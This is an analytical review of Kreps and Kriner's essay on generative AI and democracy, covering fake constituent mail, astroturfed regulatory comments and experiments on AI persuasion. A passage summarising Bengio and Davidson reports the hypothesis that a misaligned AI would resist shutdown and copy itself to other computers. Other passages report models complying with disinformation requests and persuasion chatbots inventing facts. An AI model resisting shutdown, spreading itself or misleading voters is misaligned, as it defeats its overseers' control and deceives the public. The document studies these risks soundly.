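# Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner on how generative AI threatens democracy

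## The 2023 essay and the debate it joined

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Most people first encountered it in ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text how to produce new text. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months. Public debate first focused on cheating in schools and lost jobs, and soon also on human extinction. In October 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, two political scientists at Cornell University, argued in *How AI Threatens Democracy* that generative AI also endangers the exchange of information between citizens and the people who govern them. Their essay appeared in the Journal of Democracy, volume 34, number 4, pages 122–131.

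Kreps directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute and had studied machine-written text for several years before ChatGPT. Kriner is a professor of American institutions. The essay's main evidence comes from a field experiment they ran in 2020, in which they sent AI-written and human-written letters to about 7,200 state legislators.

In a democracy, officials have to learn what citizens want, and voters have to learn what officials have done. Kreps and Kriner argue that generative AI threatens both because it can produce plausible text without limit and at almost no cost. Enough of this text in legislators' inboxes hides voters' wishes from officials, and enough of it in the news and on social media hides officials' actions from voters. Once everyone knows that any message may be fake, neither side can be sure what to believe. Kreps and Kriner also think that a large enough volume of drivel can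 drown out what matters, even if none of it is false.

### Representation, accountability and trust

Kreps and Kriner sort the harms under three "pillars" of democratic government. One is representation, by which they mean what the political scientist Robert Dahl described in *Polyarchy* as "the continued responsiveness of the government to the preferences of its citizens." Officials can respond only to preferences they can discover. Polls help, and Kreps and Kriner grant that polls are mostly immune to AI-generated content, at least for now. But most citizens know little about most policies. Legislators therefore have good reason to attend to the minority who hold strong views on an issue and care about it, and who make those views known by writing letters.

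Kreps and Kriner explain more clearly why a letter carries information in *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, an article they had written that March for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They point to the effort it takes to write one. Someone who writes to an official about school funding probably cares about it. If a program can write a thousand different letters on the subject in an afternoon, a letter is no longer evidence of that effort, and the official learns much less from it. The same reasoning applies to notice and comment, the US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider the public's written comments.

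Accountability is citizens' ability to reward or punish officials for what they did, mainly through elections. It depends on voters having a roughly accurate picture of officials' records. Kreps and Kriner fear that a steady stream of misinformation, tailored to particular groups or even individuals, could distort that picture so badly that voters would no longer be judging what officials actually did.

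Kreps and Kriner call trust, meaning citizens' confidence in media, government and one another, the most important currency in a political system. They worry mainly that people who cannot tell real from fake will stop believing either. They are less concerned that people will fall for fakes. Political views are entrenched and persuasion is hard, they say, so false stories will not necessarily change many minds. Kreps had made the same point in May 2023 in *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation*, a set of slides for the US president's science advisers, where she described the risk that people "believe everything…or worse, nothing at all."

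Trust also connects the parts of the argument. Kreps and Kriner expect voters who believe nothing, if they do not tune out altogether, to rely more on party loyalty, which deepens polarisation. Similarly, a legislator who suspects that some letters are fake may discount the genuine ones too. A campaign of fakes can therefore do harm even when nobody falls for it, because knowing that such campaigns exist is enough to make people doubt honest messages.

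Kreps and Kriner's claims about accountability and trust are in tension. If persuasion is as hard as they say, it is unclear how misinformation could distort voters' views of their representatives enough to spoil an election. They do not address this in the text, but a note offers a possible answer. It cites a 2022 article on motivated reasoning by Andrew Little, Keith Schnakenberg and Ian Turner, and uses the term "desensitization" for what happens to the link between an incumbent's performance and voters' beliefs. The natural reading is that the link weakens, which can happen without anyone changing sides. If misinformation makes good and bad records look much the same, an official has less to gain from a good one. This argument seems easier to defend than the one in the body of the essay, which requires misinformation to mislead voters in a particular direction.

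### Four kinds of message

Much depends on what counts as a fake. People who discuss AI and political mail often conflate four kinds of message that raise quite different problems.

| Message | Who wrote the words | Does the named sender exist? | Did that person choose to send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form letter | An organisation, with the same text for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| AI-assisted message | A citizen with AI help | Yes | Yes |
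| Synthetic message in a real person's name | AI | Yes | No |
| Synthetic message from an invented person | AI | No | No such person |

Form letters are an old and mostly harmless nuisance. A group drafts the text, and real people who hold the view add their names. An office that receives four hundred identical copies can recognize a campaign and weigh the letters accordingly.

Kreps and Kriner say in the abstract of *How AI Threatens Democracy* that asking a chatbot to help draft a letter to an elected official could bolster civic engagement. They are also open to legislators using AI. In a talk at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Kreps presented experiments on whether legislators who work with AI can become more responsive to citizens. The findings pointed to the importance of disclosure and of keeping a human accountable.

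Kreps and Kriner are concerned with synthetic messages, which no citizen wrote or approved. Some are signed with the name of a real person who knows nothing about the letter, and others with an invented name. In the Brookings article, they recount that one AI-written email in the 2020 experiment came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who was also "a single father raising a daughter," which made at least one legislator suspicious. The essay treats messages under stolen and invented names alike, as false constituent sentiment that malicious actors can generate at scale. The difference could matter in practice. An office that checks names against the voter roll may catch an invented constituent but won't catch a stolen name, and the person whose name was stolen ends up on record with an opinion they may not hold.

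Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary citizens, and Kreps and Kriner trace American examples back to at least the 1950s. They think AI makes these campaigns harder to detect. In 2017 an astroturf campaign sent the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, more than eight million comments against its net neutrality rules. The Brookings article, unlike the later essay, adds that a college student on the other side used a script to submit another seven million. Both efforts were crude. Only 6 percent of the 21.7 million comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38 percent of the total, whereas a language model could have worded every comment differently.

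An AI-assisted letter from a real nurse may read exactly like a synthetic letter from a nurse who does not exist, and AI may well have worded both. They differ only in whether the sender exists and consented, and officials cannot tell either from the text.

### Automated lobbying and the fear of losing control

In January 2023, nine months before the essay came out, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier warned about machine-written political mail in a New York Times op-ed. Kreps and Kriner allude to the op-ed, which Schneier reposted as *AI and Political Lobbying* (2023), in their first paragraph. Sanders and Schneier predicted that ChatGPT could write comments to regulators, letters to local newspapers and millions of social media posts a day. They said it could do the work of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which tried to influence the 2016 US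 election, without the agency's budget or its hundreds of employees.

Sanders and Schneier, though, worried more about targeting than about the flood. A system trained on legislatures' public records might work out which member of Congress has the most leverage over corporate taxation or military spending. It could concentrate on undecided members while the bill is in committee, then shift to the majority party as a floor vote approaches, with a message written for each person. Human lobbyists already do this, but their expertise is scarce and expensive, and their firms tend to stay within one state because law and procedure vary so much between states. Software might remove both limits. Sanders and Schneier allowed that cheap strategic advice could also help people who cannot afford a lobbyist, but they expected the already powerful to gain most, since lobbying still takes money and insiders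 with access to legislators.

The two warnings overlap but describe different failures. Kreps and Kriner's scenario depends on deceiving people about who is speaking, which a lobbyist with an AI strategist need not do. A rule that every letter must come from a verified constituent would therefore hamper Kreps and Kriner's malicious actor considerably but barely affect the lobbyist.

By the summer of 2023 the debate also included the risk of human extinction from AI. In May more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Kreps and Kriner cite Roose's report on their first page, but write that an existential threat from generative AI is "neither plausibly imminent, nor necessarily plausible." They say that the philosopher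 Nick Bostrom's scenario, in which a machine told to make paperclips eliminates everything that stands in its way, is not on the verge of becoming reality. They call the consequences for democracy, by contrast, "immediate and severe." Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) reported in July that many experts also considered misinformation a much more imminent risk than extinction.

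Kreps and Kriner's essay was one of six in a 2023 journal symposium, *Will AI End Democracy?* Other essays were about the data that autocracies collect, AI's effect on inequality and jobs, and the redesign of democratic institutions. The essays immediately before and after theirs concerned humans losing control of AI.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio (2023), a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, began with a familiar problem in economics. People cannot specify in advance everything they want from someone who acts for them, so a capable agent may follow its instructions literally and defeat their purpose. Bengio called this gap between instructions and purpose misalignment. He argued that even a slight misalignment could be dangerous in a very capable AI, because staying switched on and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal.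 Such a system would resist being shut down and might copy itself to other computers. No one yet knew how to build an AI guaranteed not to behave this way. Bengio acknowledged that some researchers disagreed, including Yann LeCun, who shared the award, but he held that with stakes this high even a tiny probability of catastrophe is unacceptable.

In *The Danger of Runaway AI*, Tom Davidson (2023), then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that experts worry about extreme harm within five to twenty years from AI systems that surpass humans in persuasion, strategy, hacking and research, and that pursue goals their designers never intended. He wrote that the danger could arrive very suddenly because advanced AI might speed up AI research itself. He therefore wanted governments to license the developers of the most advanced systems before any harm became visible. In a later interview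 with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson estimated a chance of around 50 percent that an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems build ever more capable AI systems, would happen within five years.

Kreps and Kriner offer little against any of this. The paperclip story illustrates the mechanism that Bengio describes, and saying that the story won't come true soon doesn't refute the mechanism. They make a judgement about timing in a couple of sentences before moving to another subject, and the rest of the essay doesn't depend on it. Synthetic letters could mislead a state senator whether or not superhuman AI is five years off, and Davidson's case for early licensing would hold even if the letters were the more immediate problem.

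The camps were also closer than the ranking suggests. Bengio listed using AI to influence elections among its deliberate misuses, and he imagined large numbers of AI "trolls" that study individual people online and then persuade them. He feared that whoever controlled superhuman AI would hold a degree of power that contradicts democracy. He therefore had misgivings about licensing, which Davidson proposed, because it might leave a few laboratories with too much of that power. In late 2026 the dispute over loss of control is still open, though the worry has spread well beyond a small group of campaigners. In a survey that Sandle (2026) described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, still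 treat the out-of-control machine as a leftover from 1990s science fiction.

Kreps and Kriner had a stronger basis for their claims about machine-written text itself, because Kreps had been testing it since well before ChatGPT. The essay builds on *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), which she wrote with Miles McCain and Miles Brundage, and on her June 2020 Brookings report, *The Role of Technology in Online Misinformation*. She and McCain had also written *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, about a forerunner of the model used in the legislator experiment.

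## Representation: can officials still learn what citizens want?

Kreps and Kriner argue that officials treat mail as a sign of strong feeling, that AI makes such mail nearly free to produce, and that officials cannot tell it from mail people wrote themselves. They conclude that officials will either misjudge the public or stop believing their mail. Hardly anyone disputes that AI makes messages cheap to produce, but there is much less evidence that officials believe the messages and act on them.

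### What the mail told officials before AI

Mail has never been a good sample of the public. In written testimony to a House committee, Neblo (2025) reported that about 22 percent of US adults say they contacted their member of Congress in the past year. He thought the true figure was nearer one in seven, because people overstate their civic activity and active people are more likely to answer surveys. This does little to weaken Kreps and Kriner's argument, because they claim only that officials can learn from mail who feels strongly, which is possible even if the people who write are not typical of the public.

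A more awkward possibility for Kreps and Kriner's argument is that offices ignore the mail anyway. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, which draws on a survey of staff in 26 offices, notes that recent investigations found little evidence of any coherent path from constituents' messages to policy decisions. But a former New York congressman recalled in The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* that staff memos before a vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls. This suggests that someone thought the messages worth counting, though the tally may not change a vote.

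Many of the messages that staff count took little effort to send long before AI. *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication* reports that staff estimate form emails make up at least 66 percent of incoming messages, and perhaps as much as 90 percent. Kreps conceded a similar point in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), saying that the move from letters to email was arguably a lot bigger than the move from email templates to GPT-3. If so, AI mainly threatens the minority of messages that look personal, which the former congressman's staff could pick out fairly easily seven years earlier. Those messages also tell an office the most.

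Federal agencies are in a different position because the law requires them to answer significant comments. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They used language models to match the claims in those comments to the agencies' responses and final rules. Agencies adopted wording from about 11 percent of the comments matched to modified provisions and 26 percent of those matched to newly added ones. These percentages cover only comments already matched to a change, not all comments, and shared wording does not prove that a comment caused the change. Still, agencies seem to read comments for their arguments, and an agency that does so has little reason to give ten thousand rewordings of one argument more weight than the original.

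### The 2020 experiment

Kreps and Kriner's best evidence concerns whether officials can tell AI-written letters from human ones. Students from the Cornell Political Union wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. Kreps and Kriner gave 12 of these letters, one for each side of each issue, to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. They had it write 100 new letters for each side of each issue, or 1,200 in all.

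Kreps and Kriner tried to keep their emails from looking like spam. They first phoned about 30 legislators' offices in seven states to ask how much email came in each week, as Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) reported. They invented senders by combining common first names from Social Security data with common surnames from the census. A program then sent each legislator an email every other day, about five in total, on average half written by students and half by GPT-3. It sent 32,398 emails to between 7,100 and 7,200 state legislators.

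Offices replied to 17.3 percent of the students' letters and 15.4 percent of GPT-3's, a relative drop of 11 percent. If the emails were split evenly, there were about 16,200 of each kind, and the AI letters received about 310 fewer replies. The standard error of the 1.9-point gap is about 0.41 points if every email is treated as independent, although five emails to one office are not quite independent. That puts the gap about 4.6 standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation, and offices did react to something in the AI letters.

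On gun control and health the two response rates were virtually identical, and on education GPT-3 did slightly better, though not by a statistically significant margin. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes it did worse. Kreps and Kriner put the gap on those three issues at 2 percent in the 2023 essay but at 4 percent in the earlier Brookings article. The 4 percent figure is more likely, because if each issue had about the same number of emails and three showed no gap, the other three must average nearly 4 points to produce the overall gap of 1.9. The essay seems to have used the overall figure by mistake.

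The correction matters a little. If students' letters on those three issues drew replies at the average rate, a 4-point gap means the AI's letters drew almost a quarter fewer replies. The findings of no difference are also less certain than they sound. With about 2,700 emails of each sort per issue, each estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so the true gap on gun control could be as large as the overall one. And if there was only one student letter per issue and side, some of the variation may reflect how engaging each student's letter was.

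### What a reply shows

Kreps and Kriner borrowed their method from studies of discrimination, in which researchers send officials emails under, say, Hispanic or Black names and compare the response rates. In those studies, unequal response rates are themselves the unfair treatment. Kreps and Kriner instead treat a reply as a sign that the legislator believed a person wrote the message. This inference depends on their assumption that a busy legislator would not answer a message that was clearly robotic.

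The "Rebecca Johnson" email shows how the assumption can be wrong. Gothamist reported that the legislator who noticed that Rebecca was a single father still wrote back, agreed about the Second Amendment, asked whether the name was right and requested a face-to-face meeting. In a simple count of replies, that email is a success for GPT-3. Other legislators had no such doubts. One thanked "Margaret," supposedly a 15-year-old whose friend had had an abortion, for supporting wider access to reproductive health care.

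A lack of reply is just as hard to interpret, since more than four-fifths of the students' letters also went unanswered. Some legislators said afterwards that they ignored letters from anyone who did not identify as a local constituent, or whose name they did not know. One legislator from a less affluent district, who said constituents there "write like they talk," took the formal AI letters for spam or mail from outsiders.

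Several of these clues would have counted against the students too, because every letter in the experiment was a fake under an invented name. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could nearly match a student at faking letters, and far more cheaply. It did not compare either with real letters, such as one from a parent whose local school is about to close. The former congressman's conclusion in The New Republic, that it is now virtually impossible to separate fake from heartfelt sentiment, goes well beyond this evidence.

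The experiment also did not test the effect of mass emailing. Most offices would hardly notice five emails on various subjects over about ten days. Kreps and Kriner worry about thousands of messages on one subject, which might distort an office's sense of public opinion or might simply make the office suspicious.

Legislators would probably find it harder to spot AI letters today than in 2020, because current models rarely make mistakes such as describing a letter writer named Rebecca as a father, and they will add street names and local grievances on request. John Kaehny of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany told Gothamist that a malicious sender could also take names from a voter database. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a newer model. Even people writing about the study have mixed up its letters. The Brookings article attributes a gun-rights letter that opens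 "I hope this letter finds you well" to GPT-3, while The New Republic attributes the same passage to a student.

Some of the legislators resented the experiment. Daniel Linville, who chairs the technology committee in West Virginia's House of Delegates, complained to a columnist in The Inter-Mountain's *Probably needs to be a law* (2023) that the professors would not answer questions about faking constituents. The columnist wrongly says that AI generated all the letters, but the objection applies equally to the half that students wrote. On the figures above, legislators and their staff wrote some 5,300 replies to people who did not exist. Many state legislators have day jobs and share a few staff. In the researchers' defence, officials who know they are being tested behave differently, university regulators gave the design an extra review, and the legislators received an explanation at the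 end. I still would not call the burden on legislators and their staff negligible.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

Kreps and Kriner extend the argument from legislators to regulators, citing the net neutrality comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) as a warning. In the essay they blame "bots," a word that obscures who was responsible. About 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article. New York's attorney general fined several "lead generators," companies that collect people's details for marketers, which had impersonated millions of real people. Blackwood strays further from the facts by saying that language models generated the comments, which were so repetitive that no language model was needed to produce them.

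The 2017 comments were fraudulent because the people named on them had not agreed to send them. An investigator establishes that by asking those people or checking the companies' records. Kreps and Kriner stress the repeated wording, but honest form letters repeat their wording too. Varied wording might have delayed the investigation, but the companies would still have lacked consent.

Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments before analysing them, so that mass campaigns would not dominate the analysis. An agency that did the same could fail to group comments that a model had reworded one by one. Sorting comments by the claims they make should work better, though it takes more effort.

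### Twenty thousand emails to an air board

The closest thing so far to Kreps and Kriner's scenario happened in southern California, where the South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people. In June 2025, its board voted on rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. Staff had spent nearly two years on the rules and expected them to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. It rejected the rules 7–5. The Los Angeles Times found that the emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. GovTech republished the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

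Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency grew suspicious and contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Of the five who answered, two said they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. QOSHE reported that an environmental campaigner separately reached four more people, who all denied sending anything. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had drafted.

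These denials are good evidence that some of the emails were fake, but they give little indication of how many. Even if the five people who replied to the agency were a random sample, three denials would be consistent with a share of fake emails anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The sample probably wasn't random, since people who discover that a stranger has used their name have more reason to reply. The agency said it could not reach a conclusion about the whole batch.

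It is also unclear what role AI played in the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that the company had not used its AI tools in this campaign, though it offers them. The company says its platform normally asks supporters how an issue affects them and tailors an email from their answers. An email that the supporter approves is AI-assisted, while one generated without asking the supporter is a synthetic message in a stolen name. The article's headline refers to "AI-Generated Comments", but its reporting does not establish that AI generated them.

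Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, said in a sponsored article, a form of advertising, that the platform "made the ultimate difference." He later described the campaign as part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. He said that the agency had explained the costs poorly and that CiviClick made it easy for residents to voice their concerns. The board also faced other pressure. A US attorney had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost. One changed vote would have tied the result, so the emails could have been decisive, but nobody has shown that they were.

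According to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 22 state and local officials called for an inquiry into this campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the Bay Area, a business-backed group emailed air regulators through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten messages sent without the named person's consent. No formal investigation of the South Coast campaign had begun when Takemura wrote in March 2026, and no prosecutor seems to have announced one since.

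If Clevinger is telling the truth about AI, the South Coast case resembles 2017 more than the future that Kreps and Kriner describe. An organizer with a large contact list could overwhelm a small regulator without a language model, though AI makes such a campaign cheaper and harder to recognize.

### How many comments does AI write?

Two attempts to count AI-written comments gave very different results. For *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank unrelated to the Cornell institute that Kreps directs, ran all 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings through software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classed 131 as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. Lambert's *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes* (2026) reports that the detector company Originality.ai flagged 215 of 707 comments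 to the Education Department, or 30 percent, as likely AI.

Both counts could be roughly right. The FCC proceedings concerned telephone networks and satellite licensing and drew mainly companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, whereas the Education Department had asked about student aid. The think tank notes that flooding is more likely in mass-comment proceedings, which it did not examine. Originality.ai sells the detector it used, so it has an interest in reporting a striking number. Neither count shows how many comments were synthetic, because a detector cannot establish whether the sender exists or agreed to the message.

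### Help for people who mean what they send

AI might also improve representation by helping people who would otherwise stay silent. To test this, Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, asked participants to write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model found writing easier, whatever their education, but did not report understanding the policy any better. Reviewers rated the AI-assisted comments higher at every level of education.

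Since the help did not favour any educational group, it should leave the gap between them about the same. Arsenault and Kreps suggest that it may still matter more to less-educated citizens, if it lifts their comments over the threshold at which officials take them seriously. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test where officials set the threshold. The results are also hard to reconcile with Kreps's earlier argument about effort. A well-made comment used to suggest that its writer understood the rule. If AI improves the comment but not the writer's understanding, officials also lose that clue, even when every comment comes from a real person.

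Another risk is that the model changes what people say. Spangher and colleagues asked several language models to comment on 558 real sets of proposed rules and compared their comments with the public's. The models imitated the style well, but only about 18 to 30 percent of their claims matched one that a real commenter had made. About 5 percent of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 percent of people's claims. When they addressed the same point as a real commenter, most models agreed most often with government or industry and least often with labour unions. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of commenter, such as a union member, did not remove the skew.

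The researchers did not give the models an individual citizen's opinion to express, so someone who tells a chatbot exactly what to argue should get something closer to their own view. Someone who only asks for a comment on a rule may send the agency a milder opinion than they hold. If enough people did this, the public would look more content with its government than it is, even if every sender were real. Kreps and Kriner's argument is about malicious actors and does not cover this case.

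### When officials stop believing their mail

Officials have already begun to doubt the messages they receive. Finney (2025) reported that Idaho legislators complained in February 2025 of fake constituent emails about repealing the grocery tax. One recipient recognized several of the names, found that the addresses were wrong, and heard from the supposed senders that they hadn't written the emails. The advocacy group under suspicion told its supporters that senators were treating their wish for tax cuts as spam. AI may not have been involved. But if any of the emails were genuine, legislators had a good reason to ignore constituents' real opinions, which is the situation Kreps and Kriner fear.

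California state senator Christopher Cabaldon asked in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" He has proposed a bill that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. By June 2026, some agencies were considering systems to screen out such comments, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

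Messages from real constituents can also exhaust officials. In *Arguing with the machine*, McCabe takes a legislator's point of view and complains about long exchanges with constituents who pass along a chatbot's arguments but have little or no commitment to them. He thinks conscientious legislators suffer most because they try to answer every point. A legislator who gives up on such messages will save a lot of time, but will also stop hearing from people like those in Arsenault and Kreps's experiment who found it easier to write with a model's help.

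## Accountability and trust: what voters can know and believe

Kreps and Kriner base their fear that elections will stop measuring officials' performance partly on Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election. Russian operatives posed as Americans online, but their posts contained small mistakes that a native speaker would not make, such as a missing "the." Kreps and Kriner think these mistakes may have made the interference less effective. ChatGPT removes such mistakes and makes it easy to write a different message for each group of voters.

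### Did bad English hold Russia back?

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Russian operation had a team of 400, which produced almost 1,000 items a week at its peak and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. Researchers still disagree about what the operation achieved. Kreps and Kriner have good reason to say that AI makes such an operation cheaper, because a language model could do most of the writing.

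Kreps and Kriner's point about grammar is weaker. In an earlier Brookings article on GPT-2, Kreps and McCain wrote that readers could spot grammatical and factual errors in AI-written stories and still think the stories were authentic. They also thought the Russians had wanted to entrench people's attitudes more than to change them, and a reader who already agrees with a post has little reason to check its grammar.

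Lack of local knowledge may have been a bigger handicap. Williams and colleagues wrote 2,200 requests for material that a disinformation campaign in Britain might use, including false voting dates for particular areas and invented scandals about members of parliament. They gave the requests to 13 language models, and most of the models complied. The few that refused also turned down harmless questions about elections. In a second set of experiments, 2,340 participants failed more than half the time to recognize items from almost every model released since 2022 as AI-written. All of those models are now at least two years old.

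At least one real propaganda outlet has adopted AI tools. *Generative propaganda* compared articles that DC Weekly, a Russian-backed site, published before and after the change. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. The researchers also showed people articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. Dolan (2025) reported in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that AI had not made the articles less credible or persuasive.

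### What a single article can do

Misinformation can spoil an election only if it changes what voters believe, and Kreps and Kriner themselves say that political persuasion is difficult. They cite two experiments on the subject whose results seem to conflict, and both used models that are now very old.

In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage gave three sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, a sentence or two from a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean ship and had each write a full article. Readers found the smallest model's article much less credible than the original, but they found the larger models' articles about as credible, and in one case more so. Another experiment used immigration stories from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press, along with GPT-2's imitations of them. It also measured readers' views on immigration, which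 none of the stories changed.

Neither the AI-generated stories nor the genuine ones changed anyone's views, which suggests that one article does little to change opinions about immigration, whoever wrote it. The result therefore doesn't show that AI text persuades badly.

The second experiment, an early version of which Kreps and Kriner cite, found large effects. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues asked 8,221 US adults in December 2021 whether they agreed with the main claims of six real propaganda articles, which journalists or researchers had linked to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4 percent agreed with the claims. Agreement was 47.4 percent among people who read the original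 propaganda and 43.5 percent among those who read an article written by GPT-3.

A small amount of human work closed that gap. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended point, and excluding them left no statistically significant difference from the original propaganda. When the researchers improved the English in GPT-3's instructions and kept only the best of its three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 percent, higher than for the original.

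The original articles contained typos and grammatical errors, and only about half of readers thought them well written. The articles still nearly doubled agreement, which is another reason to doubt that clumsy English limited Russia in 2016.

The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. Goldstein and colleagues asked people whether they accepted factual claims, most on unfamiliar subjects, right after they read an article making the claim. Most Americans have an opinion about immigration, but few know anything about Saudi Arabia and the border wall. A state senator's vote on a water bill is much more like the Saudi question than like immigration. Most voters have never heard of the vote, so a false report about it doesn't contradict anything they already believe.

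Kreps and Kriner could resolve the tension in their essay if party loyalty and opinions on big issues are hard to shift but beliefs about a particular official's record are easy to corrupt. But a false belief harms accountability only if it affects how people vote. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite studies in which fact-checks corrected people's beliefs but hardly changed their feelings about candidates or their voting intentions. If corrections make little difference to votes, false reports may make little difference too. That is only partly reassuring, since it would mean that many voters were not judging officials on their records in the first place.

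### Conversations with a chatbot

Kreps and Kriner mostly treated AI as a source of text that people come across online. Later experiments have found larger effects when people talk to AI.

The largest set of experiments, also published in Science, is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with chatbots instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. A conversation with GPT-4.5, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, moved participants about 10.5 points compared with a control group. A 200-word message by the same model moved them about 7. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained among people who had talked to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model.

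Smaller studies have not always found that conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues ran two American studies for *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) and found that neither interactive messages nor ones tailored to the recipient were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

The large study mostly agrees with the small ones about tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots information about the person they were talking to, such as age, party and reasons for holding a view. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Kreps and Kriner had written that microtargeting, combined with believable AI text, "could revolutionize disinformation campaigns," but so far the evidence is against this claim. The experiments did not test the other use of targeting, finding the people most worth reaching.

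Facts were more persuasive than personal details. The chatbots persuaded people most when instructed to supply plenty of facts and evidence, but they then made more mistakes. About 81 percent of the chatbots' claims across the whole study were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive, since one model that the researchers told to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive.

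This result is more worrying for accountability than it may appear. An official with a good record normally has an advantage in a factual argument because the truth is favourable. If invented facts work about as well as true ones, much of that advantage disappears. This is close to the "desensitization" that Kreps and Kriner mention in their note.

Lin and colleagues studied candidates instead of issues. Before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly matched each of 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already favored their assigned candidate and had more effect on people who did not. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump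 voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of support. Experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland gave similar results. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

Newer AI models can be more persuasive than skilled debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared them with ordinary people and with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000, but they moved opinion 4.6 points less than the AI did. Ordinary people moved it 8.2 points less. The AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters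 averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Kreps and Kriner's remark that little can change people's prior sentiments now looks too strong. But everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on their results, because it is unclear how many people would keep up a demanding political discussion with an AI outside a survey.

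### The elections of 2024

Simon and Altay argue that AI did not cause the "tech-enabled Armageddon" that some commentators predicted for the elections of 2023 and 2024, when nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote. They think AI mattered much less than older problems, such as politicians' willingness to lie.

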